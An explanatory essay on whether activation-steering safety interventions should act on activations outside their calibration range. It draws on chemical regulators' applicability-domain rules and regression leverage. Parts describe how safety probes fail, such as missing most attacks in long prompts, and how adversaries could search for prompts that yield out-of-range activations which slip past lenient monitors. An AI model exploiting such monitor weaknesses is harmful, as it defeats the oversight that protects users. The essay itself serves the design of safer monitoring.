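# Should safety interventions act or abstain on activations outside their calibration range?

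## Activations, steering and the data an intervention is fitted on

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers mostly shape its behaviour before release, through training. Other safety measures work while the model is running, changing some of the numbers it computes on the way to each word to make unwanted behaviour, such as toxic language or deception, less likely. The size and direction of the change come from examples, usually a few hundred but sometimes a few thousand. In use, the model receives inputs that were not among the examples, and some of these produce internal numbers quite unlike any that the examples produced. If such an input also looks harmful, the safety measure can apply its correction anyway, leave the numbers alone, or pass the case to a different safeguard. Choosing between these options requires some understanding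 of what the numbers are and where the correction comes from.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. In an example from *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026), the word "cat" becomes the identifier 1777, which a lookup table maps to a long vector. That vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer mixes in information from the rest of the text, so the vector for "bank" differs between a sentence about rivers and one about mortgages. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token such as "sleeps", appends it to the text and repeats the process.

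An activation is the vector that a model computes at one layer for one token. In Llama 2 7B, the Meta model that Braun studied, each activation has 4,096 numbers and there are 32 layers, so a conversation of 500 tokens yields 16,000 activations. Each activation is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, and many human-readable properties of text, such as sentiment or refusal, seem to correspond roughly to directions in that space. Braun thinks it is almost certainly false that nearly every property has its own tidy direction. But enough properties correspond roughly to directions for the idea to be useful, and steering relies on this.

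### The additive steering rule

Steering means changing activations while the model runs in order to change its behaviour. The simplest rule is

h′ = h + αv

where h is the original activation, v is a steering vector (a direction in activation space that strengthens or weakens some behaviour) and α is a number that sets the strength. The remaining layers then process h′ exactly as they would have processed h. The commonest choice of v is a difference of means:

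v = (mean activation of the wanted examples) − (mean activation of the unwanted examples)

so that v points from the unwanted behaviour towards the wanted one. *From Weights to Activations* (2026), an overview of such methods, describes how the recipe grew from a single contrasting pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", to averages over many pairs, which give more robust vectors.

In one of Braun's datasets, a question offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week. Braun runs the model on it twice, once with the impatient answer filled in and once with the patient answer, and records the activation at the answer token in layer 13 each time. Subtracting one activation in this pair from the other cancels most of what the two runs share (the topic, the wording, the format) and leaves something close to the difference between an impatient choice and a patient one. Braun averages this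 difference over 250 questions to get one vector.

In a larger example, *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three models play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, with 240 questions and five sets of instructions for each character. They subtracted the mean activation of the full role-playing answers from the mean activation of the model's ordinary assistant answers to get a direction, the Assistant Axis. Projecting an activation onto this direction (taking its dot product with a unit vector along it) gives a single number that roughly measures how assistant-like the model's current state is. Much of the argument about ranges can be followed using this one number.

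The shift αv is the same for every h. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that its effect on the text still depends on h, because the later layers respond to the whole of h′. Adding a fixed vector therefore assumes that a shift that was right on average for the fitting examples is also right for the current activation. This assumption sometimes fails even on familiar inputs. Braun cites earlier work in which a vector that helped on average had the opposite of the intended effect on a sizeable share of individual inputs.

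### Probes and calibration sets

A probe is a simple classifier or regressor that reads a property from an activation, h. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activation's numbers, w·h + b, and raises a flag if the result passes a threshold. Probes add little computation because the model has already computed h. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes using probes to detect requests for help with cyber-attacks. This work informed Google's deployment of probes in its Gemini models.

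The calibration set consists of the examples used to fit an intervention's correction and those used to set its thresholds. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2026) names its parts. Source examples show the unwanted behaviour, target examples show the wanted behaviour, and control examples are neutral text that the intervention should leave unchanged. Target examples can also serve as controls when the wanted behaviour is broad, such as ordinary inoffensive language. Using them as controls for a narrow behaviour, such as a particular refusal phrase, would make the model start refusing harmless requests.

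The datasets used to fit interventions are small, and people choose them for contrast rather than coverage. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) used 356 toxic and 379 non-toxic sentences from a public collection to steer models away from toxic language. On a toxicity scale from 0 to 1, the toxic sentences all scored above 0.875 and the non-toxic ones below 0.0275. A merely rude sentence may have no near neighbour in either group. These sets also contain only a few hundred points, while the activations have a few thousand dimensions. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues warn that with so few examples, a linear classifier can separate its training data perfectly by fitting noise, and they compress the activations to fewer dimensions before fitting anything.

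Setting an alarm threshold also requires data. Suppose a developer wants to be 95% sure that an alarm will go off on no more than 5% of harmless cases. The most cautious threshold the data can supply is the highest score among m harmless examples. It is too low only if all m examples fall in the bottom 95% of harmless scores. The probability of that is 0.95^m, which drops below 0.05 at m = 59, so the developer needs at least 59 examples. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) derives this minimum and notes that the guarantee covers only new cases from the same distribution as the 59. More calibration data can sharpen the threshold, but it can't ensure that deployment cases resemble the calibration set.

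### Perplexity as a rough gauge of damage

Steering a model too strongly ruins its text. *In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) includes a reply in which an over-steered model reached "Here are some common" before breaking down into repeated fragments of words. Such damage is usually measured by perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, which indicates how surprising a text is to a language model. A perplexity of 20 means the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 20 equally likely tokens each time. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), a model steered along one deception-related direction had a perplexity on a standard text collection of 7.62 at strength 0.5, 44.13 at 1 and 401 at 1.5. Steering with random vectors left perplexity near the baseline.

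Perplexity is less reliable when it is measured on the steered model's own output, because repetitive text is very easy to predict. Pletenev (2026), in *Perturbation, Not Provenance*, found a setting where perplexity was only 1.15 times its normal level even though one completion in ten had collapsed into repetition, and others where steering pushed perplexity below normal. *Steering at the Source* (2026) reports no clear correlation between perplexity and coherence under steering. Macocco and colleagues found that the share of distinct words in a text tracked fluency more closely. A large rise in perplexity is therefore decent evidence of damage, but a normal value is only weak evidence that there is none.

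### The range of what?

A fitted rule interpolates on cases within the range of its data and extrapolates on cases beyond it. A straight line fitted to the heights of children between four and twelve predicts an eight-year-old's height well but gives an absurd height for a forty-year-old. The line is the same after age twelve, but there are no data there to expose its errors. *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about steering in the outer tail of the unwanted examples, where samples are scarce and the correction's error is therefore probably higher. The paper presents this as a fair assumption, not a measurement.

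The calibration range is the region of activation space that the calibration set covers, under some stated measure. Chemists use a similar concept, the applicability domain, for models that predict the properties of molecules. The definition of calibration range is ambiguous, though, because "covers" could refer to any part of the calibration set.

Rodríguez and colleagues base their range on the unwanted (source) examples, from the lowest to the highest value on each coordinate. Vogels and colleagues base theirs on the wanted (target) examples, out to the distance within which 95% of them lie. The source range helps show whether the correction was fitted on starting points like the current activation. The target range describes what is normal for well-behaved text, which makes it a better test of where a steered activation ends up. An activation typical of toxic text can be inside the source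 range and well outside the target range. A single boundary could also be drawn around all the examples, but if the two groups lie far apart, as groups taken from the two ends of a toxicity scale might, it will include the empty region between them as if the data covered it.

The choice of inputs matters just as much. Lu and colleagues used English data to set a threshold along the Assistant Axis, and their intervention pushes activations that fall below it back up. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) compared this threshold with the average default state of the model Qwen3-32B in 31 languages. Only English was above it. The intervention would therefore treat a routine answer in Swahili as a drift away from the assistant, when the input is only unlike the data used to set the threshold.

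Even with the inputs fixed, the range depends on which tokens the experimenter reads. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, kept the steering procedure constant and varied only the activations used to build the vector. The steering success rate was 0.476 when these came from the last token of the prompt, just before the model began to answer, and 0.198 when they were averaged over a finished answer. States before and after the behaviour appears are different populations, so a range built from one is a poor guide to the other. Ranges and thresholds also become outdated. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) shows that harmless updates to a model can shift a fixed threshold's false-alarm rate even when the probe still ranks cases almost as well as before.

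### The harm check and the range check

A harm check tests whether an activation shows the unwanted behaviour, and a range check tests whether the correction was fitted on similar activations.

A harm check can easily be mistaken for a check on whether an activation lies within the calibration range. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues usefully separate when to steer from how to steer, and they decide when to steer with a logistic regression probe trained to distinguish source examples from control examples. The probe's output, between 0 and 1, scales the intervention, so neutral text passes almost unchanged. But the output rises the further an activation lies along the probe's weight vector, even where there are no examples. An activation far beyond every source example can therefore score 0.999 and receive the correction at almost full strength.

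Harm checks also have calibration ranges. Kramár and colleagues trained a simple linear probe on short prompts, and it missed 13.69% of attacks in short test prompts and 99.13% of attacks in very long ones. A clean result from a harm check is therefore much weaker evidence of safety when the input is unlike the probe's training data.

When an activation is within the calibration range, the natural course is to correct it if the harm check detects harm, since the correction was built for that situation, and to leave it alone otherwise. The decision is harder when the check detects harm in an activation outside the range, because the reason to intervene is strongest where there is the least evidence that the intervention works.

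### A numerical example

In a simple example, higher values on one coordinate of activation space indicate more harmful activations. The source examples have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1, and they range from 1 to 7, about what several hundred draws from a normal distribution would produce. The target examples have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. The unwanted source examples vary less than the target examples, which Rodríguez and colleagues describe as typical when the aim is to suppress a behaviour.

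| Value | Against the source examples (range 1 to 7) | Against the target examples (mean 0, standard deviation 2) |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | outside | half a standard deviation below the mean |
| 2 | inside | one standard deviation above the mean |
| 6 | inside | three standard deviations above the mean |
| 10 | outside, 3 above the highest example | five standard deviations above the mean |

The value −1 is out of range for the source examples but ordinary for the target examples, and the reverse is true of 6. Neither case is hard to decide, because −1 needs no correction and 6 is the kind of value the correction was fitted on.

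Suppose a new activation scores 10. Any harm check with a threshold between the two means flags it, and a range check fails it whichever group supplies the range. It might be the familiar behaviour in a more intense form, in which case it needs at least as much correction as a 6. Or it might be something else that happens to score high on this coordinate, such as text in a language missing from the calibration set, in which case the higher score doesn't mean it is worse than a 6. A formula fitted on these examples will produce a corrected value for 10 just as it does for 4, but the examples can't show whether that value is good.

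## How chemical regulators define and use an applicability domain

For about twenty years, chemical regulators have worked on what to do with the number a fitted formula returns for a case unlike its data. The activation that scored 10 poses much the same problem. The regulators' formulas, called quantitative structure–activity relationships (QSARs), predict a substance's properties, often its toxicity, from its molecular structure. Regulators accept QSARs partly because nobody can test everything. *Computational Approaches to Chemical Hazard Assessment* (Luechtefeld and Hartung, 2017) reports that more than 80,000 commercial substances need evaluation under the reformed US chemicals law, far more than the regulator can handle by traditional methods. In the European Union, companies must report on the hazards of every compound they use in quantities above one ton a year. A QSAR can sometimes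 meet that requirement at a fraction of the cost of an animal test.

A QSAR describes each molecule by a few numbers, called descriptors, such as its weight or how well it dissolves in fat. The chemist then fits a formula that relates the descriptors to a measured property. One such formula, fitted on 86 chemicals, predicts how poisonous a substance is to the fathead minnow, a small freshwater fish:

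log LC50 = −0.723 log Kow − 2.159

LC50 is the concentration, in moles per litre, that kills half the fish. Kow is the ratio of the substance's concentration in octanol, a stand-in for body fat, to its concentration in water. Each tenfold rise in Kow lowers the lethal concentration by a factor of about five. Like the linear probes described earlier, this formula uses fitted weights to turn a description of a case into one number, and it does so for any input.

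### The five principles of 2004

In November 2004 the member countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, agreed on what information should accompany a QSAR that a regulator is asked to consider. The OECD's *Principles for the Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* (2004) are these:

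1. A defined endpoint. The developer states exactly what the model predicts and which experiment measures it, since different protocols can give different answers.
2. An unambiguous algorithm. Other people can reproduce the predictions and check the model's performance for themselves.
3. A defined applicability domain.
4. Evidence of performance. The developer reports how well the model fits its own data (goodness of fit), how little it changes when some of those data are left out (robustness) and how well it predicts new cases (predictivity).
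5. A mechanistic interpretation, if possible. A model without one can still be useful, but the developer should have looked for a link between the descriptors and the effect.

According to the explanatory note to the third principle, QSARs are "reductionist models" that work only for certain structures, properties and mechanisms. The countries agreed that every model needs a domain before they agreed on how to define one, and they recommended further work. Much of that work went into Chapter 4 of the OECD's *Guidance Document on the Validation of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* (2007), which regulators still use as a reference.

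### What the domain covers

The OECD's 2007 guidance defines the applicability domain as the space of chemical structures and responses "in which the model makes predictions with a given reliability". The definition uses the word "given" because there is no absolute boundary between good and bad predictions. A narrower domain makes the predictions inside it more reliable but leaves more chemicals without a usable prediction. How narrow it should be depends on what the regulator needs the prediction for.

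The guidance illustrates the idea with primary alcohols, a series in which each member has one more carbon atom than the last. Suppose a chemist has measured the narcotic effects of ethanol, propanol, butanol, hexanol and heptanol, and fitted a line relating the effect to molecular weight. The domain includes pentanol, which the chemist did not measure, because it belongs to the same series and its weight (about 88) lies between those of butanol and hexanol. Methanol (32) is lighter than ethanol (46), and octanol (130) is heavier than heptanol (116), so both are outside the domain, although the line may still be right for octanol.

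But formulas like this one sometimes fail toward one end of a series. For one series of aldehydes, a formula relating toxicity to Kow works for the shorter molecules but fails for those with more than ten carbon atoms, which poison by a different mechanism. In a related series, acrolein, the smallest member, is considerably more toxic than the formula for the others predicts.

Molecular weight is only one way in which a new chemical can differ from the old ones. The OECD distinguishes several kinds of domain, which overlap:

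- The structural domain is the set of molecular fragments that occur in the training chemicals.
- The physicochemical domain is the range of their descriptor values.
- The response domain is the range of the measured effects.
- The mechanistic domain is the set of ways in which the training chemicals produce the effect.

Octanol is inside the alcohol model's structural domain but outside its physicochemical domain. Phenols and anilines are different chemical classes, but one formula can cover both when predicting narcosis in aquatic animals, because they cause the same kind. One formula could not cover both when predicting mutations, because aromatic amines (the family that includes anilines) have considerable potential to cause them and phenols do not. Whether a molecule is in the domain therefore depends partly on which effect the model predicts.

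### Ways to draw the boundary

The guidance reviews four statistical ways of drawing a boundary around the descriptor values.

| Method | A chemical is inside if | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges | every descriptor lies between the lowest and highest training values | includes empty regions; ignores correlations between descriptors |
| Convex hull | it lies within the smallest convex shape that contains all the training chemicals | still includes empty regions; slow to compute with many descriptors |
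| Distance | it lies within a set distance of a fixed point, usually the centre of the training data | assumes a normal distribution; ignores how many chemicals lie at each distance |
| Density | there are enough training chemicals around it | leaves fewer chemicals inside |

Suppose the training chemicals have two descriptors that rise together, so the points lie close to a diagonal from (1, 1) to (9, 9), with a gap between 4 and 6. A new chemical at (2, 8) passes the ranges test, although no training chemical resembles it. The convex hull correctly excludes it. But both methods accept a chemical at (5, 5), in the middle of the gap. Distance from the centre does even worse, giving this chemical the best possible score because (5, 5) is the centre. Of the four methods, only a density estimate would detect that the region is empty.

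For the steering ranges described earlier, Rodríguez and colleagues use the ranges method in this table, and Vogels and colleagues use the distance method. Leverage, the usual distance measure in regression, has its own warning value. The convex hull is nearly useless for activations. For example, Macocco and colleagues used 735 sentences. One activation from each gives 735 points, which span at most 734 dimensions. In a space of several thousand dimensions, their hull has no volume, so almost every new activation lies outside it, even if the text is ordinary.

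Developers can also combine tests. The OECD describes a four-stage procedure in which a chemical must have descriptor values within the range of the data, resemble chemicals that the model predicted correctly, contain the reactive group thought to cause the effect, and pass a check on what the body might turn it into. A prediction that passes all four stages deserves more trust than one that passes a single test, but fewer chemicals pass all four. Only the first two stages have obvious counterparts for activations.

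### Wrong inside the domain, right outside it

A prediction inside the domain can still be wrong, because the chemical may act by a mechanism that the training data do not include. In the guidance's example, hydrocarbons poison aquatic life by narcosis, with or without a halogen atom added to the chain, and so do simple esters. But if the halogen sits right next to an ester's carbonyl group, the molecule reacts chemically with large biological molecules, and its toxicity rises drastically. A model fitted on halogenated hydrocarbons and on esters would have data on both parts of this molecule but not on the combination, and the molecule's weight and Kow could be within the range of the training data.

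A possible parallel in steering is the vectors Braun mentions, which help on average but have the opposite of the intended effect on a sizeable share of familiar inputs. It is unclear whether a second mechanism causes those cases, but a range check would not have caught them.

According to the OECD, a model can also predict reliably beyond the descriptor values and responses in its training data when developers define the domain by mechanism. A toxicologist who knows that octanol acts on the nervous system just as heptanol does has a reason to extend the line by one more carbon atom. Good results inside the range are no substitute for knowing the mechanism. The aldehyde formula worked up to ten carbon atoms, but that success did not show that the mechanism would change beyond that length.

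The OECD concludes that domain methods can support an expert's decision but cannot make it.

### How closely distance tracks error

A domain boundary is useful only if predictions get worse with distance from the data, and on average they do. In *ToxLens*, Strømme, de Sá and Ascher (2026) trained a neural network to predict the results of 11 kinds of toxicity test. The network was better at telling toxic molecules from harmless ones when they resembled its training data, and its predicted probabilities for those molecules were also more accurate.

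These are averages over many molecules. *Comparative Evaluation of Applicability Domain Definition Methods for Regression Models* (2024) stresses that an individual molecule close to the data can have a larger prediction error than one far away. A distance threshold therefore separates molecules into groups with different error rates, but it can't identify which individual predictions are wrong.

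Distance from the training data may not be the best predictor of error. In *Efficiency of different measures for defining the applicability domain of classification models*, Klingspohn, Mathea and colleagues (2017) say that a classifier is unusually likely to be wrong when a molecule is unlike the training data or lies close to the boundary between the two classes. They expect closeness to the boundary to be the stronger sign. They also cite an earlier comparison on one data set, in which measures based only on descriptors did worse than measures that used information from the fitted classifier.

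The finding that confidence does better than distance comes from test sets whose molecules mostly resemble the training data to some degree. It gives little reason to trust a probe's confidence on activations far from the data. This is a problem for the case at the centre of the dispute about steering, an activation that scores 10. That activation is far from both the data and the harm check's threshold, so a confidence measure would rate the check's result among its most reliable classifications.

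In the presentation *Applicability Domain*, Hanser (2018), a researcher at the toxicology software company Lhasa Limited, argues that the term "applicability domain" mixes up three questions, which a user should ask in order: whether the model can be applied to this chemical (applicability), whether this particular prediction is reliable enough for the purpose (reliability), and whether the prediction clearly supports one answer (decidability). The model's designer sets the limits of applicability, for example by excluding polymers or any molecule with a fragment missing from the training data. The user sets the limits for reliability and decidability, because they depend on what the prediction is for. An average accuracy of 83% might be fine for screening a million candidate compounds, but someone assessing the risk of a single compound needs to know how reliable that one prediction is.

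For a steering intervention, the range check answers the first question, applicability. The second requires evidence of how well the correction worked on similar activations. The third, decidability, depends on whether the harm score is clearly above or below its threshold. The activation at 10 is outside the calibration range, but its harm score is far from the threshold, so a system that checked only the score would not detect that the activation is out of range.

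### What regulators do with an out-of-domain result

The OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) extends the 2004 principles from models to individual predictions, because a valid model can still produce an unacceptable prediction. Under the framework, assessors check that the input is correct, the substance is in the domain, the prediction is reliable and the prediction suits the regulatory purpose. If the substance is clearly outside the domain, the prediction "should not be considered further" unless somebody can justify using it. The framework's example of a justification is that no laboratory test is technically possible and the regulator still needs a number.

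For a substance near the edge of the domain, whether to accept the prediction depends on the separate assessment of reliability. A prediction outside the domain can also become acceptable if new data show that the model performs well on similar substances that nobody had tested when the developers built it. The OECD singles out predictions of no effect from models that look for known dangerous fragments, since such a model may predict no effect only because its developers had no data on the fragment in question. The OECD's second edition, published in 2024, adds a format for reporting results that rest on several predictions.

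Setting a prediction aside leaves open whether the substance is dangerous, but the rules for impurities in medicines require a classification. Drug regulators in Europe, the United States and elsewhere apply guideline M7 of the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) to impurities that might damage DNA. If nobody has tested an impurity, the company can run two QSARs on it, one built from expert rules and one from statistics. If neither raises an alert, the impurity goes into class 5, and the company can treat it as non-mutagenic. An impurity with an unexplained alert goes into class 3, and the company must test it or keep it below a limit, generally 1.5 micrograms a day for long-term treatment.

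The European Medicines Agency's *ICH M7(R2) Questions and Answers* (2023) says that an out-of-domain result from one of the two models does not qualify an impurity for class 5 without additional assessment. That assessment can be a comparison with similar chemicals that have been through the Ames test (a standard laboratory test of whether a chemical causes mutations in bacteria), an expert's examination of the structure, or a third model whose domain includes the impurity. The same answer calls it "unlikely" that a mutagenic structure would give an out-of-domain result, because chemists understand well how structure relates to DNA reactivity. The FDA's *M7(R2) Assessment and Control of DNA Reactive (Mutagenic) Impurities in Pharmaceuticals* (2023) is the American version of these questions and answers.

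In *Principles and procedures for handling out-of-domain and indeterminate results*, Amberg, Andaya and colleagues (2018) examined how often chemicals with such results are mutagenic. They pooled confidential Ames results for 15,886 chemicals, mostly from drug companies, and compared them with the output of both kinds of model. Overall, 17.25% of the chemicals were mutagenic.

| Statistical model | Rule-based model | Chemicals | Share mutagenic |
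|---|---|---|---|
| negative | negative | 7,978 | 8.1% |
| out of domain | negative | 2,027 | 11.8% |
| out of domain | out of domain | 1,558 | 11.8% |
| out of domain | positive | 296 | 36.2% |
| negative | positive | 499 | 37.5% |
| positive | positive | 1,253 | 59.7% |

Even when both models were out of domain, the share of mutagens was below the overall rate, so an out-of-domain result was not in itself a sign of danger. But the share was nearly 50% higher than among chemicals that both models had cleared. Treating all 2,027 chemicals in the second row as safe would have passed about 239 mutagens, and treating them all as unsafe would have sent about 1,788 non-mutagens for testing or control. The first row contains roughly 646 mutagens that both models missed even though the chemicals were inside their domains.

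In these data, a statistical model's output could still be informative outside its domain. Some of the models calculated a probability of mutagenicity even for chemicals outside their domain, where their developers did not vouch for them. Among such chemicals that the rule-based model had cleared, 8.8% were mutagenic when that probability was below 0.2, compared with 17.1% when it was between 0.2 and 0.4. When the rule-based model was positive, its prediction was about as likely to be correct whether the statistical model was negative or out of domain.

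Amberg and colleagues suggest that many of the out-of-domain chemicals were new drug molecules that lack reactive parts. If so, the rate was low because of the kind of molecule that drug companies make, and it would not carry over to a different population of chemicals.

In practice, companies usually investigate out-of-domain results further. Among impurities in drugs approved in 2016 and 2017, 18% had an out-of-domain result. For out-of-domain or inconclusive results, companies relied on expert knowledge in 70% of cases, on another model in 6% and on testing or control in 21%. They did nothing further in the remaining 3%.

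Expert review can clear an out-of-domain impurity or flag it. One impurity contained a fragment missing from the statistical model's training data, but reviewers put it in class 5 because it differed from the drug only by a harmless hydroxyl group and the drug had already tested negative. Another raised no alert in the rule-based model and was outside the statistical model's domain. A second statistical model gave an inconclusive result but highlighted a group of atoms called an oxime. The most similar compounds containing that group were mutagens, so reviewers put the impurity in class 3.

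When reviewers find no supporting evidence, Amberg and colleagues advise running an Ames test or treating the impurity as mutagenic. Lhasa Limited's *ICH M7 Expert Review Workshop Webinar Presentation Slides* (2023) give similar advice. If one model's result is positive and the other's is out of domain, the reviewer will probably conclude that the impurity is positive. If one result is negative and the other is out of domain, the overall result is uncertain, and the cautious choice is to call the impurity positive, although strong evidence can justify a negative conclusion.

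*COM guidance statement (G11)* (2026), from the UK's Committee on Mutagenicity, also recommends a thorough expert review. It repeats the European Chemicals Agency's view that predictions for chemicals outside the domain are normally unreliable and hard to justify, but it objects to assuming that all these chemicals are mutagens, because that could add needless cost and delay. It cites a 2021 study in which expert review overturned 75% of out-of-domain calls.

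These texts treat "out of domain" as a reason to seek more evidence, not as a sign that the chemical is safe. They treat it as a sign that the chemical is unsafe only when that evidence can't be found.

### The five principles applied to steering

No regulator asks for anything like this from a steering intervention, but the principles translate fairly directly.

| Principle | What the developer of a steering intervention would document |
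|---|---|
| Defined endpoint | the behaviour to reduce, who or what scores it, on which prompts and with what threshold |
| Unambiguous algorithm | the model version, layer, token positions, steering vector and strength, and the exact rule for when to apply them |
| Domain of applicability | the inputs, languages and tokens in the calibration set, and the measure and boundary that define its range |
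| Fit, robustness and predictivity | results on the calibration examples, stability when the vector is refitted on part of them, and results on new inputs |
| Mechanistic interpretation | evidence for why changing this direction changes the behaviour |

An endpoint can be defined very specifically. Under ICH M7, the EMA wants models trained on data from the standard protocol for one bacterial test, and "causes mutations" would be too vague an endpoint. "Less harmful" is even vaguer. If a vector is fitted to lower a particular toxicity classifier's score, its endpoint is that score. Claiming that the text is less harmful in any wider sense requires separate evidence.

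The domain entry has to give separate ranges for the harm check, the correction and the corrected activation.

The OECD warns that developers who use test data while building or choosing a model will overestimate how well it predicts. Someone who tries ten steering strengths on a set of prompts and reports the best result on those same prompts makes this mistake. Reporting how results change with distance from the calibration data, as Strømme and colleagues do for molecules, would also help, because a good average can hide poor results far from that data.

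The fifth principle is the hardest to satisfy, and it matters most for acting outside the range. An accurate probe shows that a direction correlates with the behaviour, and a successful steering experiment shows that changing the direction affects the behaviour on the inputs tested. To justify a correction far from those inputs, a developer would need to know that the same cause operates there. Chemists can often explain how a molecule damages DNA, and the EMA's judgement of "unlikely" relies on that kind of knowledge, but developers have no comparable knowledge for most steering vectors.

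### Where the analogy fails

A QSAR predicts a molecule's property without changing the molecule. A wrong prediction for octanol doesn't make octanol more toxic, and a later test can correct it. A steering rule, however, changes the activation it is applied to, and every token the model generates as a result becomes part of the text from which it computes later tokens. In the earlier numerical example, a fixed shift of −4 moves a typical unwanted activation from 4 to 0, the mean of the wanted examples. The same shift moves an activation of 10 to 6, which is still typical of the unwanted examples. If the 10 came from something else, such as an unfamiliar language, the shift may damage a harmless answer.

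Steering also has no way to set a prediction aside while the question stays open. A manufacturer can wait for a test of an impurity of unknown status, or keep it under a limit that protects patients whether or not the QSAR prediction was right. When a steering system abstains, the unchanged activation goes on to produce text. If the harm check has flagged that activation and no other safeguard acts, abstaining has the same practical effect as putting an unreviewed impurity in class 5, which the M7 questions and answers rule out. Applying the correction isn't equivalent to class 3 either, because the correction depends on the same data that may not cover the activation. A closer equivalent would be a safeguard that doesn't depend on those data, such as refusing to answer.

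Regulators also have time to let an expert spend an afternoon on one impurity or have a laboratory run another test. A steering system decides while the model is generating text, possibly at every token. A second probe trained on different data could work at that speed and serve the same purpose as the third QSAR, but an expert couldn't review each case.

Finally, nobody selected the mutagens in Amberg and colleagues' data to take advantage of lenient review outside the domain. People who want harmful output from a language model, however, can try thousands of prompts and keep the ones that work. If the system leaves out-of-range activations alone, some of those prompts will produce such activations, and the share of harmful cases outside the range will rise. A low rate of harm measured there before anyone had a reason to look for such prompts would be a poor guide to the rate afterwards.

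## Measuring how far an activation lies from the calibration data

A system that treats out-of-range activations differently needs a measure of distance from the calibration data and a cut-off. QSAR developers often borrow both from linear regression, using leverage as the measure and a rule of thumb for the cut-off. This works well with one or two descriptors and takes a minute by hand, but it fails with thousands of dimensions and only hundreds of examples, and the substitutes classify different activations as in range.

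### Leverage and prediction error

A linear regression predicts a response y as a weighted sum of the numbers in x, plus noise. In the fathead minnow formula, x consists of log Kow and a constant 1 for the intercept. For a probe, x is an activation with the same constant added, and y might be a harm score. (Statisticians write leverage as h, so the activation, which was h in the steering formula, becomes x.)

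Let X be the table of fitting data, with n rows, one per example, and p columns, one per weight. If the true weights are β and the noise ε has variance σ², the measured responses are y = Xβ + ε, and least squares estimates the weights as

β̂ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy = β + (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀε

Noise in the fitting data therefore passes into the weights, and from there into every prediction. For a new x, the prediction xᵀβ̂ misses the true average response xᵀβ by xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀε. The variance of this miss is σ²h(x), where

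h(x) = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x

is the leverage of x. A new measurement at x also has noise of its own, with variance σ², so the prediction error has variance σ²(1 + h(x)).

The name "leverage" makes more sense for the fitting examples. As Hoaglin and Welsch (1978) explain in *The Hat Matrix in Regression and ANOVA*, an example's leverage is the weight of its own measured response in its own fitted value. It lies between 0 and 1, whereas the leverage of a new case has no upper limit. At a leverage of 1, the fitted line passes exactly through the example, whatever its measured response. The leverages of the n fitting examples add up to p, so their average is p/n.

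### The link to Mahalanobis distance

Mahalanobis distance, D, is distance from the mean in units of the data's own spread. With one descriptor it is just the number of standard deviations. With several, it uses the covariance matrix S, which records how much each descriptor varies and how they vary together:

D² = (x − x̄)ᵀS⁻¹(x − x̄)

Suppose two descriptors have mean 0, standard deviation 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are the same Euclidean distance from the mean. The squared Mahalanobis distance, D², is about 4 for (2, 2), which follows the trend in the data, and 80 for (2, −2), which goes against it.

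Leverage and D² are the same measure on two scales. Bartley, Hanks and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying and characterizing extrapolation in multivariate response data*, derive the link in a few lines. Subtract the mean from every descriptor, which changes the intercept but none of the predictions. XᵀX then splits into two blocks, n for the intercept and (n − 1)S for the descriptors, so its inverse splits into 1/n and S⁻¹/(n − 1). Multiplying by x on both sides gives

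h = 1/n + D²/(n − 1)

The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) states this as a theorem for models with an intercept.

In the earlier numerical example, one activation scored 10. If there were 500 source examples whose scores had mean 4 and standard deviation 1, then D for that activation would be 6, D² would be 36 and h would be 0.074. The standard deviation of the prediction error would grow by a factor of √1.074, or less than 4%.

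That figure greatly understates the uncertainty, because the formula assumes that the straight line holds as well at 10 as it does at 4. It counts only the noise in the estimated weights and leaves out the chance that the relationship itself changes, as it did for the aldehydes with more than ten carbon atoms. Bartley and colleagues give an example from American lakes, where a straight line relates phosphorus to algae reasonably well in the middle of the range but not at the extremes.

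For the additive steering rule, even the 4% disappears, because the vector v is the same for every activation and the noise in estimating it is therefore the same at 10 as at 4. The only doubt about steering the activation at 10 is whether a shift that suited the source examples also suits it. Leverage is still useful there because it depends only on x, so a developer can compute it for any set of activations. But it only shows where data are thin and doesn't estimate how wrong the correction will be.

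### The warning value and the Williams plot

The OECD guidance gives 3p/n, three times the average leverage, as the usual warning value. The fathead minnow formula has one descriptor and an intercept, so p is 2, and with 86 chemicals the warning value is 6/86, or 0.07. By the formula linking h and D, this flags any chemical more than about 2.2 standard deviations from the mean log Kow. If the data were normally distributed, about two of the 86 training chemicals would exceed the warning value, but six do, as do two of the eight chemicals held back for testing. This rule can therefore place a chemical outside the formula's domain even if that chemical was used to fit the formula.

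Hoaglin and Welsch suggest another cut-off, 2p/n. Bartley and colleagues describe a rule from the statistician Cook that classes a new case as an extrapolation if its leverage exceeds the largest leverage in the fitting data.

Leverage can catch unusual combinations of values that a check of each descriptor's range would miss. Hoaglin and Welsch use data on ten wooden beams to predict strength from specific gravity and moisture content. Beam 4 is not extreme on either measure, but it is light and dry while the other light beams are moist. This gives it the highest leverage of the ten, 0.604, which is just above the 2p/n cutoff (0.6 here) and well below the 3p/n cutoff (0.9).

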